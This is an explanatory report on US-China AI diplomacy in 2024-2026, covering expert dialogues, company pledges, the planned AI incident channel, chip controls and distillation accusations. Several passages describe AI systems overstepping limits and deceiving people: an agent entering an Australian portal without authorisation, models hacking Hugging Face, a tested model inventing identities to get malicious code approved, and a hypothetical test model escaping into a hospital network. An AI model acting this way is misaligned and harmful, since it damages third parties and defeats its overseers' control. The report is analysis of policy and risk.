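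The dialogue's most plausible influence was on the sentence about nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi agreed on in Lima. The experts had already found that both sides wanted to keep humans in control of nuclear launch decisions. Colin Kahl, who led the American team, said he was proud that the presidents had endorsed the principle.

The experts' contribution is hard to judge. The United States had adopted the principle in 2022, when Kahl was in charge of policy at the Pentagon, so the American experts may have got the idea from their government. The experts more plausibly influenced China's position. Chinese experts could explore the idea with Americans for years before their government had to commit itself, and could tell their government that it was not a trick. No Chinese official has confirmed this.

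While the two governments met in Geneva in May 2024, American and Chinese experts with close ties to government held longer talks in Thailand, according to DefenseScoop (2024). In October 2025, former officials, scholars and people from industry met in Beijing for the eighth round of a dialogue on the digital economy. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025) lists AI, semiconductors and proposals for more contact between the governments among the subjects they discussed. American officials had refused to negotiate on chips in Geneva, so private meetings were one of the few places where the two sides could discuss them calmly.

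### What Chinese companies have promised

The scientists have asked for legal duties, but so far companies on both sides have mostly made voluntary commitments. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the 16 that made safety commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, stating what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would stay below that level. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not stay below it. This is stronger than anything in the Hiroshima Code, although each company sets its own limits.

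Zhipu missed the deadline that many Western signatories met, even though its chief executive had signed the Beijing red lines less than a year earlier.

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed a separate domestic pledge through the AI Industry Alliance. It covers far more of the Chinese industry than the Seoul list. The companies promised to set up safety teams, red-team their models, protect data, be more open about their systems and research frontier safety. The pledge resembles Western ones in most respects, but it does not commit companies to stop at a set level of risk.

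There is little public evidence on whether the seventeen have kept their commitments. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave both Zhipu and DeepSeek failing grades in a comparison of company safety practices. It cautioned that its criteria rewarded public disclosure, which is less common in Chinese business, and that Chinese companies rely less on self-regulation because the state already regulates them. This defence is fair for content controls but weaker for biological weapons or loss of control, because China's pre-release checks seem to have focused on other things.

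The same month, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks. The laboratory is a state-backed institute whose director had just attended the scientists' dialogue. Chinese companies that wanted to keep a promise like Zhipu's now had a domestic example to follow.

### Three company heads at the Security Council

On 23 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Hugging Face addressed the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have a veto. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted governments to begin with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and finally a global system for raising the alarm, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). Sam Altman of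 OpenAI called for fast, shared reporting of incidents and said his company had slowed its development before and would do so again.

Clément Delangue, whose company Hugging Face runs the main website for sharing open AI models, disagreed with them about where the danger lies. He told the Council that control of AI by a few companies and countries was a bigger risk than powerful AI itself. OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face that summer. When his staff tried to defend the company with closed American models, the safeguards blocked them, so they used an open Chinese model instead.

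All three proposals suit the companies that made them. Roytburg points out that Anthropic and OpenAI sell closed models, and that only a few rich companies could easily afford the testing and verification they recommend. Hugging Face depends on people continuing to publish open models. Amodei had also argued after the Paris summit that democracies must keep the lead in AI, which gives Chinese listeners another reason to suspect his motives.

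People with a stake in a proposal can still be right, and some of these proposals would burden the companies whose leaders made them. Under a reporting system, OpenAI would have to tell governments about failures such as the attack on Hugging Face. Altman's promise to slow down is worth less, because OpenAI alone decides when to keep it. Amodei's proposed ban on biological weapons would require Anthropic to give up almost nothing, but that is also why governments might agree to it quickly. Delangue's story is evidence that safeguards can hinder defenders, but it does not show that open models are safer overall, since an attacker could have downloaded the same Chinese model.

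The Carnegie Endowment recommends that American officials draw on companies' expertise in talks with China while remembering that the companies have their own interests. This is sensible, particularly since a lack of shared technical ground hampered the official talks in 2024. The recommendation would be easier to follow if Chinese companies spoke as openly as American ones. However, according to an article by Tsinghua University's security centre, CISS, laboratory leaders in both countries are starting to talk more about preparing for artificial general intelligence.

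### Influence without authority

Unofficial talks are useful largely because governments can disown them. R. David Edelman, a former American official who has taken part in the Brookings dialogue for years, calls this "total deniability" in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). Serving officials also rarely have time for a hundred hours of discussion or a fifty-page study. Edelman describes the relationship as one of mutual interest, not mutual trust.

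Deniability also helps the talks survive. The Brookings dialogue continued through two changes of American president and the worst of the disputes over Taiwan and the balloon. But China gains little by cancelling a meeting of professors, because few people in Washington would notice, so the dialogue's survival is weaker evidence of success than it looks. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, one of the dialogue's founders, said in 2025 that it had built understanding among the experts but tension between the two countries had limited its progress. Ryan Hass of Brookings calls the progress "very jagged", with some meetings that achieve nothing and occasional sudden advances.

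Fewer people may also be in contact than the number of dialogues suggests. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, takes part in both the Tsinghua dialogue and the scientists' meetings, which Yao, Bengio and Russell have led since 2023. A small group can build trust, but its members may come to agree with each other more than with the officials they advise.

Those officials still have to decide. On the Chinese side, they need a "green light from the top," says Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

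The scientists' language seems to have reached China's top leaders, though perhaps not with the same meaning. Xi mentioned the risk of losing control of AI in a speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026, for the first time that outside observers know of. Specialists writing in DigiChina's *Forum* doubt that he meant what AI safety researchers mean. The day before the speech, an essay in the party's main theory journal had used a broader idea of human control, which included preserving people's own judgement and power. A party leader could strongly support that idea and still see no need to test whether a model would deceive its developers.

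## The 2026 dialogue and the channel for AI incidents

Official talks on AI resumed in 2026, about two years after the single round in Geneva. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led for the United States. In September the two governments agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. By early December there was no public sign that it was operating.

### Trade negotiators take up AI

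Tariffs dominated relations in 2025. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in Geneva that May to calm a trade war, and again in London, Stockholm, Madrid and Kuala Lumpur later that year. As far as is known, AI safety was not on their agenda. When Trump and Xi met at an air base in South Korea on 30 October, Xi named AI as one of several fields in which the countries could cooperate, but no government talks on it followed.

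The official process restarted with Trump's state visit to China from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first by an American president in nine years, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). Before the trip, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed only that the two sides were discussing arrangements for it, but Fudan University inferred from this that diplomats were working on AI.

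On the second day of the visit, Bessent told CNBC that the "two AI superpowers are going to start talking". The governments would set up a "protocol", mainly to keep AI models away from "non-state actors", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Beijing Says China, US Should Work Together to Promote AI Governance*. China confirmed on 19 May that the presidents had agreed to hold talks between their governments. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the talks were meant to promote AI's development and improve its governance. As after the Woodside meeting in 2023, the Americans described a security problem, while the Chinese described a broad field for cooperation.

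No official session is known to have taken place that summer. On 25 August Chinese agencies and the Asia Society, an American non-profit, took part in a Track 1.5 meeting in Beijing with AI on its agenda, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026).

### A summer of escaped models

ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) lists two incidents among the events that made AI the most anticipated subject of the September summit. In June, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. In August, it emerged that during a British security test, an Anthropic model had created fake identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code.

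OpenAI's models also broke into Hugging Face. Chinese developers rely on Hugging Face to distribute their open models, so Beijing had a reason to want to know what had happened, even though both companies are based in the United States.

These incidents showed how easily one could set the United States against China, though none did. The agent that entered an Australian system could have entered a Chinese one, and Beijing would have had much more reason than Canberra to suspect the American government of sending it.

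Public alarm grew after the AI researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei then called for stricter regulation of frontier AI. Amodei argued that this would require cooperation with China, but warned against letting China become the dominant AI power.

Neither government welcomed the idea at first. According to ChinaTechNews, Trump dismissed the existential fears as a "sick conspiracy" to help China catch up, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" meant to keep the United States ahead. So each government suspected that a slowdown would benefit the other. A warning line was easier to accept because it would not slow AI development in either country.

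### The New York meeting

Bessent proposed such a line on 20 September, when he and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met He Lifeng and trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters. The two governments would use it to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent told reporters that he wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats" and more transparency between the two leading AI powers, according to Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*.

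Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, adds that Bessent presented the idea as a communication channel and nothing like a treaty. Earlier that month, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei had reported a longer American list that included cyberattacks carried out with AI, the misuse of AI agents, and a request that laboratories in both countries share information about threats.

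China did not immediately accept. Li called the talks "not bad" and confirmed that they had covered AI. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the discussions on trade as candid and constructive but did not mention the American proposal. The two sides agreed to meet again about AI but did not set a date or place.

Greer said that export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment were excluded from the talks. American officials had taken the same position in Geneva in 2024, but the Chinese delegates raised the controls anyway. In New York, the negotiators were also discussing tariffs, so Beijing could gain something it wanted without any change to the controls. That may partly explain why these talks went better than the ones in Geneva.

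The choice of negotiators also brought the American approach closer to China's. In 2024, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Beijing seemed to treat the AI dialogue partly as a way to stabilise the whole relationship, as it had treated climate talks. Washington saw it as a matter of national security and technology governance. By 2026 both sides had assigned AI to officials who managed the relationship through trade.

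It helped that Bessent and He Lifeng already knew each other and could speak to their presidents. But neither is a specialist in AI, and even if trade negotiators design the channel, engineers still need to decide what an alert should contain. The arrangement also ties AI safety to the trade talks, so a failed tariff deal could halt the AI dialogue, much as the dispute over Taiwan halted climate talks in 2022.

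### Two texts after the Washington summit

Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its account, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on the evening of the 25th. China's cabinet, the State Council, published an English text the next day, which also appeared as Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). AI is the seventh of the eight items in the State Council's text.

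| Point | White House fact sheet | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits" | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agree to establish one for "AI incidents" |
| Name of the technology | Both leaders agreed to call it "super intelligence" | Not mentioned; uses "AI" |
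| Definition of an incident | None | None |
| Who runs the channel | Not stated | Not stated |

The sentences on AI match almost word for word, apart from the name of the technology. As with the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons, this is good evidence that officials negotiated the wording, even though each government published its own text. After Woodside, only the American text connected the talks to safety, but this time both texts mention risks as well as benefits.

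Beijing has not confirmed that it agreed to the term "super intelligence". The Chinese text does not list such an agreement among its eight items, and two months later Xinhua still reported Xi as speaking of artificial intelligence and Trump of super intelligence. The difference probably has no practical effect, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI. The channel for "SI incidents" therefore covers AI incidents in general, not only those involving systems beyond human ability.

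Both texts call the November meeting the "next" exchange, which suggests that the governments counted New York as the first. The governments "agreed to establish" the channel, which is a promise to create it later. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), an analysis for the American non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, says that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

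Trump had lowered expectations on the morning of the main talks. "I want to leave it exactly where it is," he said of super intelligence, and claimed that China's position was the same. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that he expected no move towards guardrails at the summit. Xi was more encouraging, telling Trump that the two sides could continue their AI dialogue and "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI".

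Trump's statement was consistent with what the governments agreed. They promised to talk and to warn each other, but neither accepted any limit on what its companies may build. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, took the same position after the summit. He supported dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

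China responded more warmly in public. On 28 September it called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

### What is public about the channel

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that some people have compared the planned channel to the Cold War "red telephone." The original hotline, which Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis, was actually a teleprinter link. It carried written messages, which gave each side time to translate and think, and operators at both ends tested it every hour. The US and Chinese governments have published no comparable details about the AI channel.

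| Question | What officials have said | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident? | The US proposed incidents that could affect national security; Bessent later spoke of "serious incidents" | The threshold, and whether near misses or attacks by criminals count |
| Who sends and answers an alert? | Nothing | The agency on each side, and whether someone is always on duty |
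| How fast must a warning come? | Bessent wants prompt warnings | Any deadline, and when the clock starts |
| What happens next? | Nothing | Whether the other side must reply, share evidence or delay retaliation |

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that Bessent wants each government to alert the other quickly when one of "its models" is involved in a serious incident. A government would therefore mainly report failures of models built in its own country. These warnings are the most valuable kind, because the country where a model was built usually learns first what went wrong, but they are also the most embarrassing to send.

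Some of the gaps may be deliberate. Governments often keep secret how a crisis line works, and American and Chinese officials could have settled more than they have announced. A public definition of an incident could also help an attacker stay just below the threshold. But companies would need to know what to report and to whom, and there is no sign that either government has told them.

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which governments negotiated after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, shows what a fuller text might look like. The United States and China both belong to it. A government must notify other countries without delay if an accident could release radiation across a border and affect their safety. The convention lists what the notice should include, such as the time, place and likely cause. A similar rule for AI would be harder to write, because no instrument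 detects an escaped model the way a radiation monitor detects fallout.

### An escaped model in a hospital network

Suppose an American company is testing an unreleased model's hacking skills. The model should be sealed off from the internet, but an engineer has misconfigured the test. The model finds a way out, treats a real network as part of the test, and enters a Chengdu hospital's computers. It copies some passwords and shuts down a server that holds patients' scans.

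The hospital's staff would probably notice the dead server before anyone in the United States knew anything was wrong. They would see that the intruder came from an American address. The company might find the problem hours or days later, when someone reviewed the test records. It would then have to decide whether to tell Washington, since the federal government relies mainly on voluntary commitments.

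An American official would next have to decide whether this was an incident under the agreement. One hospital with a broken server may not look like a national security event. It would if surgeons had to cancel operations, or if the model had entered forty hospitals. But the full damage is rarely clear in the first hours, when a warning would be most useful. A high threshold would lead officials to wait, while a very low one could produce too many minor alerts for either side to handle.

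Once the official decided to send an alert, someone in Beijing would have to receive it and pass it on. The Chinese trade team negotiated the arrangement but could not repair a hospital network, so the alert would have to go to the police, the internet regulator or health officials, and then to Chengdu. Without a route arranged in advance, it could be held up overnight in the wrong office.

Washington would also have to decide how much to include in the alert. To remove the model, the hospital would need to know which software flaw it had used, but Chinese intelligence could use the same information to break into every other network with that flaw, including American ones. Washington could send only the addresses and passwords involved, which would help the hospital but leave the flaw unfixed. As far as is known, the agreement does not cover this choice.

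Beijing might also not believe the story, because an AI accident would be a convenient excuse for a spy agency that had been caught. A warning would be more convincing if it arrived before the hospital traced the attack, and detailed test records would help further. The company would probably be reluctant to hand them over, because they could reveal how its model works.

Even so, the channel could help. Without it, Chinese officials might conclude that the United States had attacked a hospital, and respond in kind. A quick message that the intrusion was unintended and that the company had stopped the model would at least give them a reason to wait.

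The reverse case would be harder to handle. Many leading Chinese models are free to download, so a criminal in a third country could use one to attack a hospital in Ohio. Because nobody in China would be running the model, neither its developer nor Beijing would know about the attack, and a Chinese promise to warn about "its models" would do little. In practice, the American government would have to raise the alarm and ask the developer for help, which would require a different kind of channel.

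### Crisis lines that went unanswered

A working line also needs someone willing to answer it, and the record on this is poor. In May 1999, during NATO's war over Kosovo, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The two governments had agreed the year before on a direct telephone line between their presidents. President Bill Clinton tried to reach President Jiang Zemin to apologise, but Jiang did not take a call for about a week.

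On 1 April 2001 a US Navy surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane made an emergency landing on the island with its crew of 24. For about twelve hours, the US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, could not get Chinese officials to answer his phone calls. China held the crew for eleven days.

The balloon crisis of February 2023 followed the same pattern, although the two defence ministries had had their own telephone link since 2008. Soon after an American fighter shot the balloon down, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to China's defence minister, Wei Fenghe. Beijing refused, and its defence ministry later said Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a call.

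The equipment was not the problem in any of these cases. Chinese officials may have been waiting for their leaders to agree on a position, since saying the wrong thing to the Americans before then would be risky. Silence can also be a message. American officials tend to think a hotline is most useful when relations are at their worst, whereas Beijing has often treated a conversation as something the other side must earn.

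An AI incident would leave less time for this. A model can copy itself or move through a network in minutes, so a twelve-hour delay could make the warning useless.

There are some reasons to expect better this time. In 1999, 2001 and 2023, the Americans called about something that had already angered Beijing, and mostly wanted to explain themselves or calm things down. An AI alert would give the other side information it needs to protect its own people, and an official who ignored it could be blamed for the damage. The alert could also go between technical offices, which could act on it before the presidents decided what to say. But if the incident looked like an attack, it would probably reach political leaders quickly, and the old habits could return.

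Kelly and colleagues argue that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking" before the first AI crisis. The two governments could start practicing with a weekly test message and an occasional exercise based on an invented incident. This would cost little, and a missed test would reveal a problem with the channel before a real incident.

The AI line may also have to work alongside a military one. The Chinese text of 26 September adds that the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". If an escaped model entered a military network, officials would need to know which line to use. Using both could produce two different American accounts of the same event.

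### From Bessent's speech to Shenzhen

On 10 November, eight days before the APEC leaders' meeting opened in Shenzhen, Bessent set out the most detailed plan yet in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in charge. He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". At that point, the governments had only agreed to establish the channel.

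Sharing testing methods would go further than the September texts, which mention only an exchange of views. It would also be a good use of the talks, because the CAC could explain its pre-release checks on chatbots and American testers could describe their work on dangers such as cyberattacks without either side handing over a model. However, Bessent was describing what he expected, and Beijing has not publicly committed to this agenda.

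Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding, a brief hug and warm words, three days after Washington tightened its restrictions on AI chips. According to Xinhua's readout, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asked for closer coordination on AI's security risks and said AI must always remain "under human control". The readout does not mention the incident channel, testing or a date for further talks on AI. Trump called for more cooperation in farm products, energy and super intelligence.

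At the APEC meeting the same day, Trump opposed global rules that could control or hold back AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) also presented the two presidents' approaches as opposite.

Yet some headlines announced that Trump and Xi had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) traces the phrase to an NBC interview with Trump. He said that both leaders thought it good to have at least minimum guardrails, but that "we didn't get into the definition". The Chinese readout does not mention guardrails. The only joint text known from Shenzhen, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), which Trump and Xi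 issued with Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, does not mention AI at all.

The reports of agreed guardrails therefore rest on Trump's description of a conversation. His remark is still a change from September, when he wanted to leave the subject as it was. He may now be willing to accept a few modest safety measures as long as no international body enforces them. But officials could not carry out an agreement whose main term the presidents chose not to define.

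### Humans in military decisions

Bessent made the other claim about Shenzhen after returning to Washington. On 20 November, he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then put it more narrowly, saying both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, includes both statements.

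The first is much broader and would cover both a drone that chooses its own target and a program that assigns supply trucks. The second would cover only the start of a major operation, so once a person had ordered an attack, machines could make many of the later decisions. Bessent did not define "major" or explain what a person must do to be "involved", and someone who approves hundreds of targets an hour is involved but has little control.

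Beijing has not publicly confirmed either version. Xi's words about human control in the Chinese readout are general, do not mention armed forces, and closely resemble a principle in China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative. Xi may well have said more in private, and China has not denied Bessent's account. But the evidence for this understanding is much weaker than it was after Lima in 2024, when the Chinese government itself published the sentence on nuclear weapons.

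The declaration with Putin would have been an obvious place for such a promise. In it, the three presidents repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and said their countries would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They did not repeat the Lima commitment to human control over the use of nuclear weapons. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), the dialogue has no timetable. Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals.

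A commitment along Bessent's lines would have required fairly little change to US policy, since the Pentagon already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It would be difficult to get the two countries' armed forces to interpret the commitment in the same way. More than a week after the meeting, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how it would work.

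Bessent insisted that competition over AI would not affect the understanding, but in the same interview he said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against the use of "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks. Chinese officials will have noticed the remark, and it may affect how frankly they report accidents with those models.

### The November session and the G20 in Miami

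The two governments had promised to hold another exchange on AI in November. It had not happened by 17 November, according to EconoTimes. By 5 December neither government was known to have announced a separate session, named its attendees or published a readout.

Officials may have met quietly. The governments could also argue that the Shenzhen meeting was itself the exchange, since the presidents discussed AI there and Bessent had said it would advance the dialogue. That would satisfy the wording of the September texts but hardly their purpose, because the presidents also had to cover trade, Taiwan and energy in an hour, which left little time to compare ways of testing a model.

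Missing the month that the two sides named in September would not prove that the dialogue had failed, because diplomatic meetings often slip. It would be more worrying given what happened after Geneva, when they agreed only to a second round "at an appropriate time" and never held it.

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Trade will be the main topic, according to AsiaOne. The presidents still have to complete a deal in which each country cuts tariffs on about $30 billion of the other's goods, and to decide the future of a trade truce that runs until 10 January. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy in Washington, said that farm trade is easier to advance than AI or chips, and that the two sides may prefer to start there.

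No AI item for the Miami meeting has been made public, and the United States, which is hosting the summit, has asked the G20 not to govern AI, according to Stan. A short announcement naming the offices that will run the incident channel would not conflict with that position, since it would concern only the two countries and regulate nothing. The presidents would have to make time for it alongside tariffs. Analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) think the unfinished tariff deal, the new chip restrictions and political changes in Washington could test the current goodwill.

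## Chip export controls and accusations of model copying

Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Commerce Department made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced American chips abroad. Since 2022 the United States has tried to slow China's AI industry while asking China's government to cooperate on AI safety. American agencies now also accuse leading Chinese developers of building their models by copying American ones.

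### How the controls work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which chips need a licence. Its main test multiplies the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100, for example, performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 4,992, above the threshold of 4,800.

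Under the original rule of October 2022, a chip needed a licence only if it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Training a large model takes thousands of linked chips, so officials expected slower links to be a serious handicap. Nvidia cut the A100's link speed to 400 gigabytes a second and legally sold the modified chip to China as the A800. In October 2023 the bureau dropped the condition on links. It also began dividing each chip's score by its area, to stop companies from getting around the limit by combining many small chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores 2,368.

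Exporters can apply for a licence to sell a more powerful chip to China, but until late 2025 US officials generally reviewed these applications with a presumption of denial. The controls also cover chips made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, because the company uses American technology.

The United States also restricts the sale of chipmaking equipment, because a country that cannot buy chips can try to make its own. The Netherlands and Japan, where several of the most important suppliers are based, adopted similar restrictions in 2023.

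The largest gap in the controls was that they covered the sale of hardware but not its rental, so a Chinese company could train a model on American chips in Malaysia without importing any. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that the rule of 16 November 2026 was meant to close this gap. Overseas data centres that serve companies from China, Russia and some other countries must now identify their end users. Sellers also need additional licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the measure as an interim final rule, which officials can put into force before the public has commented.

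### Four years of changing rules

| Date | American step | Chinese response | AI talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences for the best AI chips and the equipment to make them | Complained to the World Trade Organization | None existed yet |
| October 2023 | Extended the controls to the A800 and similar chips | Required licences for graphite exports | China went to Bletchley two weeks later and agreed to official talks in November |
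| December 2024 | Added advanced memory chips and 140 more companies | Banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | The second round promised that August never took place |
| April to August 2025 | Stopped sales of the H20, then allowed them for a share of the revenue | Questioned Nvidia about the chip's security and discouraged purchases | None |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Allowed licensed sales of the much stronger H200 | Few orders | The presidents agreed on new talks in May 2026 |
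| November 2026 | Restricted remote access and sales to five more countries | Xi met Trump as planned | Bessent reported an understanding on military AI |

China has mostly responded to the controls with trade measures of its own and has not boycotted talks on AI. The controls have affected what the two sides discuss more than whether they meet. In Geneva in 2024, the Chinese delegates soon turned from AI risk to chips.

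Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, which included a complaint about "unilateral coercive measures", the day after the United States issued its October 2023 rule. Chinese officials must have written most of the initiative earlier, but the rule gave other governments a new example of what Beijing meant.

American policy then became less consistent. In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have limited chip sales to most of the world. The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025, before it took effect. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that largely removing controls on countries other than China would allow large-scale smuggling to continue. Washington now requires licences for five more countries, which suggests that officials came to share some of this concern.

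The reversal on chips for China itself was larger. The H200 scores about 15,800, more than three times the threshold and nearly seven times the score of the H20. Washington had refused to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China in April 2025. Trump eased the ban as part of trade talks, in return for 25% of the revenue, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected that this was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea".

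But China has not bought many H200s, still the most advanced chip it may buy under licence. In an interview that AsiaOne reported in November 2026, Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" and attributed it to China's effort to develop its own chips. Beijing has good reason not to depend on a supplier that Washington can cut off again. Relief from the chip controls may therefore be worth less to China than its complaints suggest, although China would probably still value access to chipmaking equipment.

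China has also found a way to retaliate, by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for motors, electronics and weapons. In September 2025 Washington extended its controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and in October Beijing announced sweeping controls on rare earth exports. Within weeks both governments suspended these measures for a year. Since then, any new American restriction has carried a larger risk for the whole relationship.

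That risk may have affected enforcement. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, provides Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, and American officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump speculated that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on sales to Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. The Commerce and Justice departments replied that they had been investigating the company since 2024.

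US officials said before the Shenzhen meeting that Trump did not plan to raise the Nvidia scandal with Xi. Ker Gibbs, a former head of the American Chamber of Commerce in Shanghai, expected it to be "in the room even if semiconductors aren't discussed" (Stan 2026, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*).

### How one model learns from another

Distillation lets a developer gain some of another model's abilities without seeing its weights. Suppose a company wants its model to write better software.

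1. It obtains access to a stronger model. American developers do not offer their leading models in China, so a Chinese company may go through intermediaries that hide where the requests come from.
2. It sends the stronger model a very large number of programming problems.
3. It saves the answers, preferably with the reasoning that led to them, because the steps teach more than the result.
4. It throws out the bad answers, for instance by running each program to see if it works.
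5. It trains its own model to give similar answers to the same problems.

The company still needs a capable model to start with, and the copy rarely matches the original in every respect. But copying saves much of the cost of working out how to produce good answers. Developers routinely use the method on their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Copying also carries a safety risk, because a company can copy a model's skill at finding software flaws without copying its refusals to help criminals.

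On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Federal Bureau of Investigation accused six China-based companies of distillation on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. In their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies write that the six extracted billions of tokens (pieces of text) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. They call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development. They think the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation, but do not claim that it ordered it.

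The agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model, and that MiniMax tried to trick Anthropic's programming tool into treating itself as a MiniMax product. They also say that companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among teams of developers, and spread requests over several providers so that no single provider would notice. The agencies call DeepSeek's stated training cost of $5.6 million for its V3 model misleading because it leaves out the value of the copied data.

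The Chinese government called the accusation "groundless", according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right. In DeepSeek's case, the agencies list twelve American models and nine skills, such as legal work and creative writing, but provide no account records or sample exchanges.

The dates are also inconsistent. The agencies say DeepSeek copied these twelve models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in late September. DeepSeek had released R1 in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later updates of DeepSeek's models, or combined the records of several campaigns. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download and use. These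 problems don't clear the companies, and the agencies may well hold better evidence than they can publish, but Beijing can point to the mistakes in the public version.

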